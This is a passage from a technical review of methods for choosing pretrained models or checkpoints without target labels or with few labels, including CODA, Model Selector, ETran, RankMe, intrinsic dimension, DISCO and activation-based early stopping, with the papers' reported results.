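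Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, compared entropy with other criteria on 12 tasks, each moving from one style of picture to another, such as sketches to photographs. Every task used the same 126 kinds of object and had 200 candidate classifiers, 20 checkpoints from each of ten training methods. The table gives the regret in percentage points.

| Criterion | Needs source labels? | Average regret | Largest regret |
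|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, consensus step only | No | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| EnsV (agreement with the average prediction) | No | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Source validation | Yes | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Lowest entropy | No | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Source validation, weighted towards target-like inputs | Yes | 17.5 | 49.3 |

Choosing the most confident classifier lost nearly twice as much accuracy as choosing by source validation. Some of the ten methods train classifiers to make confident predictions on the target, which probably makes entropy less informative here.

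### Pseudo-labels

A classifier's predictions, called pseudo-labels, can also replace the target labels in a score such as LEEP or LogME. They shouldn't come from the candidate being scored. In the earlier LEEP example, the checkpoint's own pseudo-labels are a, a, b, b, so its LEEP is −0.295 whatever the true labels are. If the true labels are a, b, a, b, the correct value is −0.686.

Pseudo-labels from another source avoid this circularity, but a classifier's rate of disagreement with them can differ from its true error rate by as much as the pseudo-labels' own error rate. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, a classifier that reproduces them exactly appears to make no errors, while a perfect classifier appears to be wrong on 10% of inputs. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) therefore treats accuracy estimation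 as a search for good pseudo-labels.

Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, try both possible labels instead of trusting one. Their method ranks models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays:

1. Sort the target X-rays by the candidate's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into equal groups.
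2. Label a whole group negative, add the same number of true positives from the source hospital, and train a simple classifier to separate the two. Test it on held-out source images.
3. Do the same with the group labelled positive and true negatives from the source.
4. Compare the two test results. A large difference means that one class dominates the group, and a difference near zero means that the candidate has mixed the classes together. The final score combines the sizes of the differences across groups.

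Larrea and colleagues ranked six models for one target dataset, using three different source datasets. They trained a small head on frozen features, and the pseudo-label method's ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.943 for every source, meaning that one pair of neighbouring models was in the wrong order. Source validation scored 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. With only 50 held-out source images, the pseudo-label method did better on all three sources, for example 0.880 against 0.706 on the smallest. But they kept all the source images used for training, so they didn't test what happens when source labels are scarce overall. The method also requires source labels for the same disease, and they didn't fine-tune the backbones.

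### Agreement among candidates

Pseudo-labels can also come from the whole pool. EnsV averages the predictions of all candidates and takes the top class for each input as the consensus label c*. Each candidate k then gets a score for how often its own answer ĉ_k matches:

Agreement(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ĉ_k(xᵢ) = c*(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Using the candidates' predictions in place of labels works well if their mistakes are independent. On a two-class task, the majority vote of five such classifiers, each right 80% of the time, would be right 94% of the time. But many models in a zoo share training data or descend from the same base model, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

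For example, suppose 100 photographs of robins and gulls include 20 of robins flying over water. Classifiers A, B and C learned from pictures in which birds over water were nearly always gulls. They classify those 20 robins as gulls and get the other 80 photographs right. Classifier D gets the 20 right but misclassifies five of the others.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|
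| A, B and C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 95% | 75% |

D is the best classifier but ranks last. Adding more classifiers trained on the same pictures would strengthen the wrong consensus, and the high agreement gives no sign of the error.

### CODA's consensus step

CODA, the method introduced by Kay and colleagues, also starts from a consensus label, but it estimates how each candidate does on each class separately. For every candidate k it fills in a confusion matrix, with the consensus class c in the rows and the candidate's predicted class c′ in the columns:

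M̂_k(c, c′) = Σᵢ 1[c*(xᵢ) = c] p_k(c′ | xᵢ)

The consensus may be wrong, so CODA gives these counts a weight of only 0.1 and adds them to a cautious default, in which every candidate is right half the time on each class. The result is a probability distribution over each candidate's accuracy. The probability that candidate k is the best is then

P_best(k) = ∫ f_k(a) Π_{l≠k} F_l(a) da

where f_k(a) is the probability density of candidate k having accuracy a, and F_l(a) is the probability that candidate l's accuracy is no higher than a. Without any labels, CODA simply selects the candidate with the highest P_best.

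Kay and colleagues tested this on 26 image and text tasks with more than 3,500 models, and report that it matched or beat earlier unsupervised selection methods on 20 tasks. It beat them all on ten and tied with EnsV on the other ten. In nine of the ties, the candidates output only class labels, without probabilities, so EnsV was the only other method they could test. The count of 20 leaves out source validation, which was available for 15 of the tasks, and including it reduces the count to 17.

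The average regret over the 26 tasks was 2.9 points, but a few failures were severe. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, both CODA's consensus step and EnsV chose a model 14.8 points less accurate than the best of 87. On Camelyon17, a test of finding tumours in tissue scans, the consensus step's choice was 11.3 points below the best model, compared with 4.3 for source validation. A user without labels couldn't have told these tasks apart from those where the consensus worked.

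### What a small labelling budget buys

CODA mainly chooses which inputs an expert should label. At each step it picks the input whose label should, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best. Once the expert supplies the true class, CODA adds 0.01 to the matching cell of each candidate's confusion matrix and recalculates P_best. A label barely helps when every candidate predicts the same class, so CODA tends to pick inputs on which they disagree. In the bird example, D disagrees with the others on 25 photographs and is correct on 20 of them.

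*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method, Model Selector, which starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being the best. After each label, it multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε if its answer was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With ε = 0.1, each label multiplies the probability of a candidate that was right by nine relative to one that was wrong. Okanovic and colleagues found that larger values of ε, which make each label change the probabilities less, often work better. They choose ε by running the selection on pseudo-labels made from the candidates' own predictions, although they note that such labels may not identify the best model by themselves.

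In tests on 18 collections with over 1,500 models, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model. To get within one percentage point of the best, it needed up to 72% fewer labels, but on three collections it needed 6% to 24% more.

Kay and colleagues later compared both methods with labelling randomly chosen inputs. The table shows the average regret over their 26 tasks, in percentage points.

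| Method | No labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | 2.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Model Selector | – | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Random labelling | – | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Fifty well-chosen labels cut CODA's average regret by about three quarters. On RTE it fell from 14.8 points to zero, and on Camelyon17 from 11.3 to 0.6. The average rose again at 100 labels because of a single task, CoLA, which involves classifying sentences as grammatical or not. CODA's regret on CoLA rose from 0.4 points at 50 labels to 56 at 100 because it switched to a model that gives the same answer for every sentence. Kay and colleagues trace this to CODA's assumption that the classes were more balanced than they were. Without CoLA, CODA's average regret at 100 labels is 0.5 points.

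In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from label-free selection. They had language-model agents write programs that train classifiers on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, then compared these with programs designed by people. To choose among the finished classifiers from the human-designed programs, they combined rankings from several label-free measures, such as how tightly the features cluster and how varied the predictions are. The average regret was 13.2 points over 12 settings on six image datasets, with a range of 1.7 to 42.7. For the agents' programs, a similar combination of measures had an average regret of 10.6 points.

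The study's drop of up to 47% comes from selecting with a small labelled validation set. It shows that using a few labels can also lead to a poor choice, at least when the validation set is noisy, but it isn't a result about label-free selection.

Lin and colleagues collected 16,977 trained programs into a benchmark for selection methods. The label-free measures were unreliable even when the dataset stayed the same. On CLEVR, an object-counting task, three clustering measures had regrets of 0% and 3% on one pair of program pools but 15% and 39% on another. Feature-based measures also can't distinguish programs that share a frozen backbone. Active selection with 25 labels or fewer generally had much lower regret, and random labelling did best on average for the human-designed programs.

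Labels used for selection can't be used for training, so Lin and colleagues also compared two ways of using a fixed number of labels. One used every label for training and chose a program without labels, while the other divided the labels equally between training and active selection. Dividing them raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points on photographs of diabetic eye disease and by up to 15 points on a driving dataset. On the other four datasets, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 29 points, depending on the method. CODA and Model Selector were unstable again. On one eye-disease task, both found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then after 40 labels switched to one that was 30% less accurate.

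### Energy and familiar inputs

The energy score in ETran doesn't need the candidates to share the target's classes, so it can rank backbones. Gholami, Akbari and colleagues (2023), in *ETran*, reason that a network's features are more reliable on inputs that resemble its pretraining data. Their score is

S_energy = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(xᵢ))

where fⱼ(xᵢ) is the j-th feature of input i. The inner part, log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), is the negative of a quantity called free energy. It is high when some features are strongly active, which Gholami and colleagues take as a sign that the input is familiar.

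The full ETran score adds two parts that use labels:

ETran = S_energy + S_class(**y**) + S_box(**b**)

S_class projects the features so that the target classes lie far apart, then computes the average probability of the correct class. S_box applies only to object detection and measures how well a linear model predicts the positions of labelled boxes around objects. For object detection, Gholami and colleagues also use the labelled boxes to extract the features, so even S_energy depends on labels there. Only the classification version of S_energy needs no labels.

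They tested it on 11 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and 11 image datasets, and measured accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Score | Needs target labels? | Average weighted tau |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from the ImageNet head's outputs | No | −0.09 |
| LEEP | Yes | 0.39 |
| Energy from features | No | 0.48 |
| LogME | Yes | 0.48 |
| SFDA | Yes | 0.50 |
| LogME plus energy | Yes | 0.55 |
| Full ETran | Yes | 0.56 |

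The energy score nearly matches LogME without using labels, and it took 5 seconds to compute, compared with 65 for LogME. Applying the same formula to the ImageNet head's outputs gave a score that had no useful correlation with fine-tuned accuracy. This supports the view that a head's predictions are a poor guide to the backbone once the head is removed.

There are reasons to doubt that familiarity explains the result. Gholami and colleagues derive the score from

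log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) − log Z

and drop log Z because it is constant. It is constant across inputs to one network, but it differs between networks, and ranking candidates means comparing different networks. The score also depends on the number and scale of the features. If every feature were zero, a ResNet-34, which has 512 features, would score 6.2, and a ResNet-50, which has 2,048, would score 7.6. Doubling a network's features and halving its head's weights would leave its ImageNet predictions unchanged but raise its energy score. The score may therefore partly reflect differences in architecture.

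All 11 networks also had the same pretraining data, so the test didn't show whether the score can identify which source dataset suits a target. Kazemi and colleagues point out that most transferability scores assume ImageNet pretraining. Even the full ETran did poorly when Zheng and colleagues tested it on a mix of supervised and self-supervised networks.

### Using a few labels to choose a starting point

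CODA and Model Selector need fewer labels to choose among finished classifiers, but that advantage doesn't carry over directly to choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune. Each new label immediately shows which finished classifiers got that input right, whereas a backbone can't predict the target's classes until someone trains a head for it, which also takes labels.

The closest evidence comes from *Active Transferability Estimation*, in which Menta, Jandial and colleagues compute label-based scores on a selected part of the target data. One of their selection methods needs no labels and picks the images whose features are furthest from those of the source data. Across seven ImageNet networks and seven datasets, LEEP's average Pearson correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.63 on these images and 0.60 on the full datasets. A version that uses every label to pick the images reached 0.70 but saves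 no labelling. On a dog-breed dataset, a random subset did almost as well as the full dataset (0.924 compared with 0.926).

A labelled subset can therefore be enough for a score like LEEP, though choosing it cleverly without labels seems to add little. The selected images also differ between backbones, so comparing many backbones this way could require labelling much of the dataset. It is simpler to label one random sample and train a linear probe on each backbone's features, and such probes did better than the dedicated scores in Bolya and colleagues' comparison.

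## Does the geometry of unlabelled features predict transfer?

ETran's energy score depends on how strongly a network's features respond to the target inputs. Other label-free scores depend on the shape the features form. Each input becomes a point with one coordinate per feature, so a ResNet-50 turns 10,000 images into 10,000 points in 2,048 dimensions. These points may fill all those dimensions or lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, and they may be evenly spread or clustered. Measuring these properties takes one pass over the inputs and needs no head, so it also works for self-supervised backbones.

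### Dimensional collapse

Much of the interest in this shape comes from a common failure in self-supervised training. Many methods train a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. A network could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same features, which would make them useless. The methods include safeguards against this, but a milder failure called dimensional collapse often remains, in which the features vary along only a few of the available directions.

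Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, explain why it should hurt a linear probe. Put the features of all inputs in a matrix Z with rank R, meaning that they vary along R independent directions, and put the one-hot labels in a matrix **Y**. Whatever weights the probe learns, its outputs have rank at most R + 1 (the extra 1 comes from the constant it adds for each class). Its squared error is therefore at least

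Σ σᵣ(**Y**)², summed over r > R + 1

where σᵣ(**Y**) is the r-th largest singular value of **Y**. A matrix's singular values measure its extent along each of its independent directions. With 100 equally common classes, features that vary along only 19 directions leave at least 80% of this total unexplained.

The bound is uninformative once the rank reaches the number of classes, and it concerns squared error rather than accuracy. A linear classifier can separate 100 classes with two features if the classes are arranged around a circle, so a low rank makes the probe's task harder but not impossible. A high rank does not guarantee high accuracy, because the extra directions may contain only noise.

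### Measures of spread

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compares seven measures of a feature cloud's shape. Four use the spectrum, which here means either the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the feature matrix or the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the features' covariance matrix. If the features are centred (shifted so that each has an average of zero), λᵢ is proportional to σᵢ².

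RankMe is a smooth count of the directions in use:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and reaches d, the number of features, when every direction has an equal share. Higher values are supposed to be better.

NE-Sum divides the total variance by the variance along the largest direction:

NE-Sum = Σ λᵢ / λ₁

A higher NE-Sum is again supposed to be better. For centred features, NE-Sum equals the stable rank, which other researchers proposed separately.

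α-ReQ assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), and estimates α from the slope of a line through the logarithms. Its designers regard a value near 1 as ideal. They rely partly on a theorem about linear networks with infinitely many dimensions and a power-law spectrum, which generalise almost optimally only when α is 1.

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, κ = σ₁/σ_min. A low value is supposed to be better, because small changes in the data then have little effect on a linear classifier fitted to the features.

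The table compares two small clouds, one with singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 and one with 10, 1, 1, 1. For the uneven cloud, the shares pᵢ are 10/13 and three times 1/13. Their entropy is 0.794, and exp(0.794) is 2.21. The eigenvalues are in the ratio 100 : 1 : 1 : 1, so NE-Sum is 103/100.

| Measure | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 4 | 2.21 |
| NE-Sum | 4 | 1.03 |
| Condition number | 1 | 10 |
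| α, fitted to all four values | 0 | 3.4 |
| α, leaving out the largest value | 0 | 0 |

NE-Sum falls furthest because it squares the singular values and compares each one with the largest. The estimate of α depends on whether the fit includes the first value, which is a problem in practice because α-ReQ has no agreed fitting range.

RankMe and NE-Sum also depend on the number of features. A RankMe of 600 is high for a network with 768 features but not for one with 2,048, so Arputharaj and colleagues also test RankMe divided by the number of features.

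### Measures of distance

The other three measures compare inputs with one another. Self-Cluster scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes q, the average squared cosine between the vectors of two different inputs. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, q would be about 1/d, so the score is

Self-Cluster = (q − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

It is 0 for an even spread and 1 when all the vectors coincide. Lower is supposed to be better.

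Diffusion spectral entropy (DSE) takes three steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of inputs, Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2w²), where w sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.
2. Divide each entry by √(gᵢgⱼ), where gᵢ is the sum of row i. This reduces the influence of densely sampled regions.
3. Take the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, divide them by their sum, and compute their entropy.

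A high DSE means an even spread and is supposed to be good. Arputharaj and colleagues set w to 10. At that setting, DSE depends on almost the same information as Self-Cluster for vectors of length 1, and the two had a correlation of about −0.999 in their experiments. A much smaller w might give different results.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, even if the cloud is curved. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator finds the distances r₁ and r₂ from each input to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In an evenly filled region of k dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like rᵏ. It follows that the chance of r₂/r₁ exceeding some value u is u^(−k), and the k that best fits N inputs is

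ID = N / Σᵢ log(r₂(i) / r₁(i))

The intrinsic dimension is about 10.5 if the second neighbour is always 10% further away than the first, and 20.5 if it is always 5% further away. Lower is supposed to be better, because earlier work found that supervised networks with a low intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer generalised better.

A set of feature vectors can have both a high RankMe and a low intrinsic dimension. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t), with t evenly spaced over [0, 2π), have six equal singular values, so their RankMe is 6. But they all lie on a single curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

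The two measures can also disagree about which checkpoint is better. In the earlier example with four bird photographs, checkpoint A groups them by species, B groups them by activity, and C doesn't group them at all. C ranks first by RankMe, which is 4 for C and 3.5 for A and B. C ranks last by intrinsic dimension, which is 1.2 for A and B but infinite for C, because its photographs are all equally far apart. Low intrinsic dimension therefore fits the cluster assumption here and high RankMe conflicts with it, but neither measure can distinguish A from B.

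### RankMe's original tests

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 networks without labels, using five self-supervised methods and many settings of each. They compared RankMe with the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets. Within each method, networks with a higher RankMe generally had more accurate probes. The trend was clearest for a method called DINO. It was hard to see on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which all the networks did about equally well.

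RankMe was computed on 25,600 source images, so it requires no target inputs. This works if networks with high-rank features on the source also have high-rank features on the target. The correlation between source and target ranks was above 0.99, although the relationship was noisier for a dataset of car models, which overlaps little with ImageNet.

They also used RankMe to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, by picking the network with the highest RankMe value. That network's linear-probe accuracy was on average within half a percentage point of the accuracy they got when they chose using ImageNet's validation labels.

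The same method is harder to use on a model zoo because Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the outputs of the projector, a small network that sits on top of the backbone during self-supervised pretraining. Published models usually include only the backbone, though a laboratory choosing among its own runs can still use the projector. Garrido and colleagues also warn against comparing different training methods by RankMe, because rank is only one of the things that affect accuracy.

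One small test with fine-tuning varied one setting in VICReg and one in SimCLR. The table gives accuracy in percent, or average precision for object detection.

| Target | Setting varied | Best available | Highest RankMe | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | VICReg covariance weight | 39.7 | 38.7 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | SimCLR temperature | 34.6 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 10% of labels | VICReg covariance weight | 62.7 | 62.7 | 0 |
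| ImageNet, 10% of labels | SimCLR temperature | 62.6 | 61.8 | 0.8 |
| Object detection | VICReg covariance weight | 79.7 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Object detection | SimCLR temperature | 81.8 | 81.0 | 0.8 |

Choosing by RankMe gives an average regret of 1.05 points, nearly as low as the 0.95 for choosing by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, which uses source labels. The average for α-ReQ is 2.25. But in four of the six rows the target images come from the source dataset, so only the object detection results test transfer to new data.

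### A comparison of 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues tested all seven measures on 260 published image networks. They computed each measure on the backbone's outputs for the target images, as a user of a model zoo can. Their results for RankMe therefore don't directly repeat the original test.

The six main datasets cover everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), food, flowers, scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT). ImageNet is the least informative because most of the networks had already trained on it. For each network and dataset, the researchers measured the accuracy of a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe on the frozen features. The linear probe was fitted with a closed formula instead of by gradual training.

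Many of the 260 networks are variants of one another, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the statistical significance of the results. To avoid this, Arputharaj and colleagues grouped networks with the same base architecture, number of features and training objective. They then resampled whole groups 1,000 times and corrected for the many correlations they tested.

The table gives Spearman's rho between each measure and linear-probe accuracy. Values in parentheses are not statistically significant. The table omits DSE because it nearly duplicates Self-Cluster.

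| Measure | Supposedly better | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Low | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Self-Cluster | Low | (−0.18) | (−0.09) | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.27 | (0.09) |
| RankMe | High | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | (0.09) | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| NE-Sum | High | 0.23 | (0.10) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
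| Condition number | Low | 0.33 | (0.16) | 0.27 | (0.15) | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Distance of α from 1 | Low | (0.09) | 0.25 | (−0.03) | 0.32 | (0.10) | 0.30 |

Intrinsic dimension is the only measure with a significant correlation on every dataset, always in the expected direction. The correlation is strong for flowers and everyday objects but weak for scenes and satellite images. The nearest-neighbour probe gave similar results, with correlations from −0.69 on Flowers-102 to −0.21 on Places-365.

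α-ReQ did badly. Where the distance of α from 1 had a significant correlation, networks further from the supposed ideal were more accurate. The fitting range also mattered as much as the small example suggests. On Flowers-102, the correlation between α and accuracy changed from 0.32 to −0.29 when the researchers stopped the fit halfway down the list of eigenvalues instead of near the end.

The condition number has some of the larger correlations in the table, but all of them are in the wrong direction. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute them to the solver, because the condition number affects how the closed formula for the linear probe behaves. With the nearest-neighbour probe, the correlation did fall to 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on Food-101. However, the solver is probably not the whole explanation, because a high condition number should make the formula less accurate, not more. When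 the researchers trained linear probes by gradient descent instead, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was still 0.35. Among RegNet networks, it stayed between 0.37 and 0.75 on the six datasets even with the nearest-neighbour probe. Network size may be part of the reason, since larger networks tend to be more accurate and, in the researchers' simulated spectra, the condition number grew with the number of features.

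The choice of probe can reverse the sign of a correlation. On a texture dataset outside the main six, RankMe's correlation with accuracy across the same ResNets and images was −0.69 with a linear probe and 0.68 with a nearest-neighbour probe.

### Architecture and network width

Grouping the networks by architecture changes the ranking of the measures. The table shows linear-probe results for the six main datasets.

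| Architecture | Networks | Intrinsic dimension: range of rho | Significant on | RankMe: range of rho | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 52 | −0.95 to −0.05 | 5 of 6 | 0.36 to 0.82 | 6 of 6 |
| RegNet | 63 | −0.64 to −0.25 | 4 of 6 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 6 of 6 |
| ResNet | 64 | −0.62 to 0.28 | 2 of 6 | 0.55 to 0.84 | 6 of 6 |
| Vision transformer | 55 | −0.91 to −0.06 | 5 of 6 | 0.18 to 0.65 | 5 of 6 |

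RankMe is a mediocre predictor of transfer across the whole pool, but it is almost always a strong one among models that share an architecture. Intrinsic dimension, the best measure overall, often fails for ResNets. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that these measures shouldn't be used to rank models with different architectures together.

RankMe's success within an architecture probably comes largely from network width. Larger members of a family usually have more features, which raises the maximum possible RankMe, and they are usually more accurate. When the researchers divided RankMe by the number of features, the correlation was significantly positive in only one of the 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, and significantly negative in eight. When they sorted the networks into four bands by number of features, RankMe had a significant positive correlation in only three of 24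 combinations of band and dataset, all in the widest band. Ranking the networks in a family by width would probably give a similar order.

Width can't help choose among checkpoints from a single training run, since they all have the same number of features. Garrido and colleagues' original tests also held width constant by using one architecture throughout, so they are better evidence for that case. Researchers have also tracked RankMe during language-model pretraining, but the comparison of 260 networks doesn't include a series of checkpoints from one run.

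Intrinsic dimension depends less on model size. After adjusting for the number of parameters, its correlation with accuracy was −0.43 on CIFAR-100, −0.67 on ImageNet, −0.66 on Flowers-102 and −0.21 on Food-101. The weak correlation on Places-365 disappeared after the adjustment (−0.02).

### Training objective

The way a network learned its features matters as much as its architecture. The table again covers linear probes on the six main datasets.

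| Measure | 32 self-supervised networks | Significant on | 209 supervised networks | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.88 to 0.28 | 5 of 6 | −0.66 to −0.11 | 3 of 6 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.91 to −0.25 | 5 of 6 | −0.15 to 0.09 | 0 of 6 |
| NE-Sum | 0.37 to 0.89 | 6 of 6 | −0.28 to 0.36 | 3 of 6, one in the wrong direction |
| RankMe | −0.18 to 0.62 | 2 of 6 | 0.18 to 0.52 | 5 of 6 |

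For self-supervised networks, Self-Cluster and NE-Sum predict transfer very well on most datasets. Many self-supervised methods explicitly push features apart to avoid collapse, so evenly spread features can be a sign that training went well. This isn't true of supervised training, which doesn't aim to spread features and tends to pull those of each class together (neural collapse is the extreme case).

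The self-supervised results are less secure than the correlations make them appear. The group has only 32 networks, and it counts the same DINOv2 networks twice, once from each of two repositories. A few others were trained further on ImageNet after pretraining.

For vision transformers, the results depend on both the training objective and the probe. Self-Cluster is close to 0 for the self-supervised transformers and close to 1 for many of the supervised ones. It had no significant correlation with the transformers' linear-probe accuracy on any of the six datasets, but its correlation with their nearest-neighbour accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.94 on all six.

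### Why intrinsic dimension fails in some groups

Intrinsic dimension measures how many ways features vary between inputs, but not whether that variation is related to the target labels. Most of the 260 networks were trained on ImageNet's labels, which encourages them to ignore differences between pictures of the same kind of object. This probably lowers the intrinsic dimension, and it helps when the target classes are also kinds of object. But recognising a scene may depend on the layout or background that such a network has learned to ignore. That would fit the weak results on Places-365 and EuroSAT. Arputharaj and colleagues also find that the measure becomes less reliable as tasks move away from broad object categories.

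This can't explain every failure, since the correlation for ResNets was only −0.06 on CIFAR-100, which consists mainly of everyday objects. In one case the measure was misleading. Among networks with 521 to 960 features, those with a higher intrinsic dimension were more accurate on EuroSAT, with a correlation of 0.35.

Estimation error also makes similar candidates harder to compare. The estimate for a single network typically varied by 7.6% from one batch of images to another. That is small compared with the differences across a varied set of networks, but two neighbouring checkpoints from one run might differ by less than 7.6%.

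Arputharaj and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the networks, so these correlations don't show how well a measure predicts accuracy after full fine-tuning. The earlier results on masked autoencoders are a reason to be cautious about assuming that the correlations would still hold.

### DISCO and changes during fine-tuning

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Pre-trained Models for Transfer Learning through Distribution of Spectral Components*, compared the features of three convolutional networks before and after fine-tuning on datasets of objects, flowers and pets. The feature components with the largest singular values generally changed least, and those values made up a larger share of the total after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues infer that these components are more transferable, and that a good pretrained checkpoint already has its features concentrated in them.

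Their method, DISCO, turns this into a score:

1. Collect the target features in a matrix Z and split it by singular value decomposition, Z = UΣVᵀ, which writes the features as a sum of independent directions ordered by singular value.
2. Divide the directions into G groups of neighbours. Six or eight groups worked best.
3. Compute each group's share of the singular values, s_g = (sum of the values in group g) / (sum of all values).

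The label-free version adds the shares of the first k groups:

S_top = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

A higher S_top is supposed to indicate better transfer, whereas RankMe favours features spread evenly over many directions. If the top group contains only the largest singular value, S_top is 0.25 for a cloud with singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.77 for one with 10, 1, 1, 1, so it ranks the two clouds in the opposite order to RankMe. Both rules are plausible, because spreading features over many directions gives a linear probe more information to use, but the directions with small singular values may hold noise that fine-tuning has to suppress.

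The full version uses labels to find out how useful each group of directions is:

DISCO = Σ_g s_g · a_g(**y**)

Here a_g(**y**) is the average probability that a simple classifier gives to the correct class. The classifier uses only group g and compares each input with the centre of each class. A direction with a large singular value therefore adds little if it doesn't separate the target classes.

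Zhang and colleagues compared the full version with other label-based scores on 11 image datasets, using accuracy after full fine-tuning. The table gives the average weighted tau.

| Pool of networks | DISCO with labels | SFDA | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 supervised convolutional networks | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 10 self-supervised ResNet-50s | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Both groups plus three vision transformers | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

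DISCO's advantage was largest in the mixed pool, where the other scores did poorly. In the two smaller pools, it was only about 0.01 ahead of the next-best score, NCTI, which uses labels. On CIFAR-10, DISCO took about 280 seconds per network, compared with about 16,000 for fine-tuning.

None of these figures applies to the label-free version. Zhang and colleagues tested the share of the top 20% of singular values only to show what the complete score adds. They advise against relying on it because the boundary between useful and useless directions differs from network to network, and because without labels nobody knows how well each direction serves the target task, especially when the target is very different from the source. Their observation that the leading directions change least doesn't show that those directions are useful, because a direction may stay the same during fine-tuning either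 because the task depends on it or because the task doesn't use it.

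## Can a few unlabelled target inputs pick a checkpoint from a training run?

RankMe, intrinsic dimension and similar measures score each checkpoint separately, without using the order of the checkpoints in a training run. Another option is to track how the network's response to the target inputs changes during pretraining and look for the point where further training stops helping.

In some runs, transfer accuracy clearly peaks before source accuracy does. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on photographs of food and fine-tuned its checkpoints to identify bird species. Accuracy on birds rose sharply in the early epochs and then declined while accuracy on food was still rising. Choosing by validation accuracy on food would have picked a checkpoint well past the best one for birds.

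*Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (Guiroy, Pal and colleagues, 2022) tries to find this turning point using five unlabelled target images. Its method, activation-based early stopping (ABE), works on networks with a few layers. In December 2025, Guiroy and colleagues generalised it as Neural Coherence and added a version for networks with hundreds of layers.

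### Four numbers per layer

Both methods run source inputs and target inputs through every checkpoint and record the activations, meaning the outputs of the units in each layer. The source inputs are usually the whole source validation set. For a layer with D units, let zᵢ be the activation of unit i and E an average over the inputs. Neural Coherence reduces the layer to four numbers, called aggregated moments:

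| Moment | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Average of E[zᵢ] over all units | How active the layer is overall |
| m₂ | Average of E[zᵢ]² over all units | How far different inputs activate the same units |
| m₃ | Average of E[zᵢ²] over all units | How large the activations are |
| m₄ | Average of E[zᵢzⱼ] over all pairs of different units | How far units are active together |

Combinations of these give other familiar quantities, such as m₃ − m₂, the average variance of a unit's activation across inputs.

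Guiroy and colleagues settled on four moments because no single statistic tracked target accuracy in every setting. In their early experiments, the average inner product between two inputs' last-layer activations rose and fell with target accuracy. With a ResNet-18, it moved in the opposite direction, and in other settings only an earlier layer or a different statistic tracked accuracy. Across their experiments on small networks, any layer and any of the four moments could give the clearest signal, though early layers did so more often.

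Five images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix, but averaging over all the units in a layer removes much of the noise. Using the same five images for every checkpoint probably also helps. If the images are unusually dark, for example, this may shift the whole target curve up or down without changing where it turns.

### Finding the turning point

Source loss and target loss both fall until the best checkpoint for the target, after which source loss keeps falling while target loss rises. Guiroy and colleagues assume that the activations follow the same pattern, so that some statistical moment of the activations moves in the same direction for source and target inputs before that checkpoint and in opposite directions after it.

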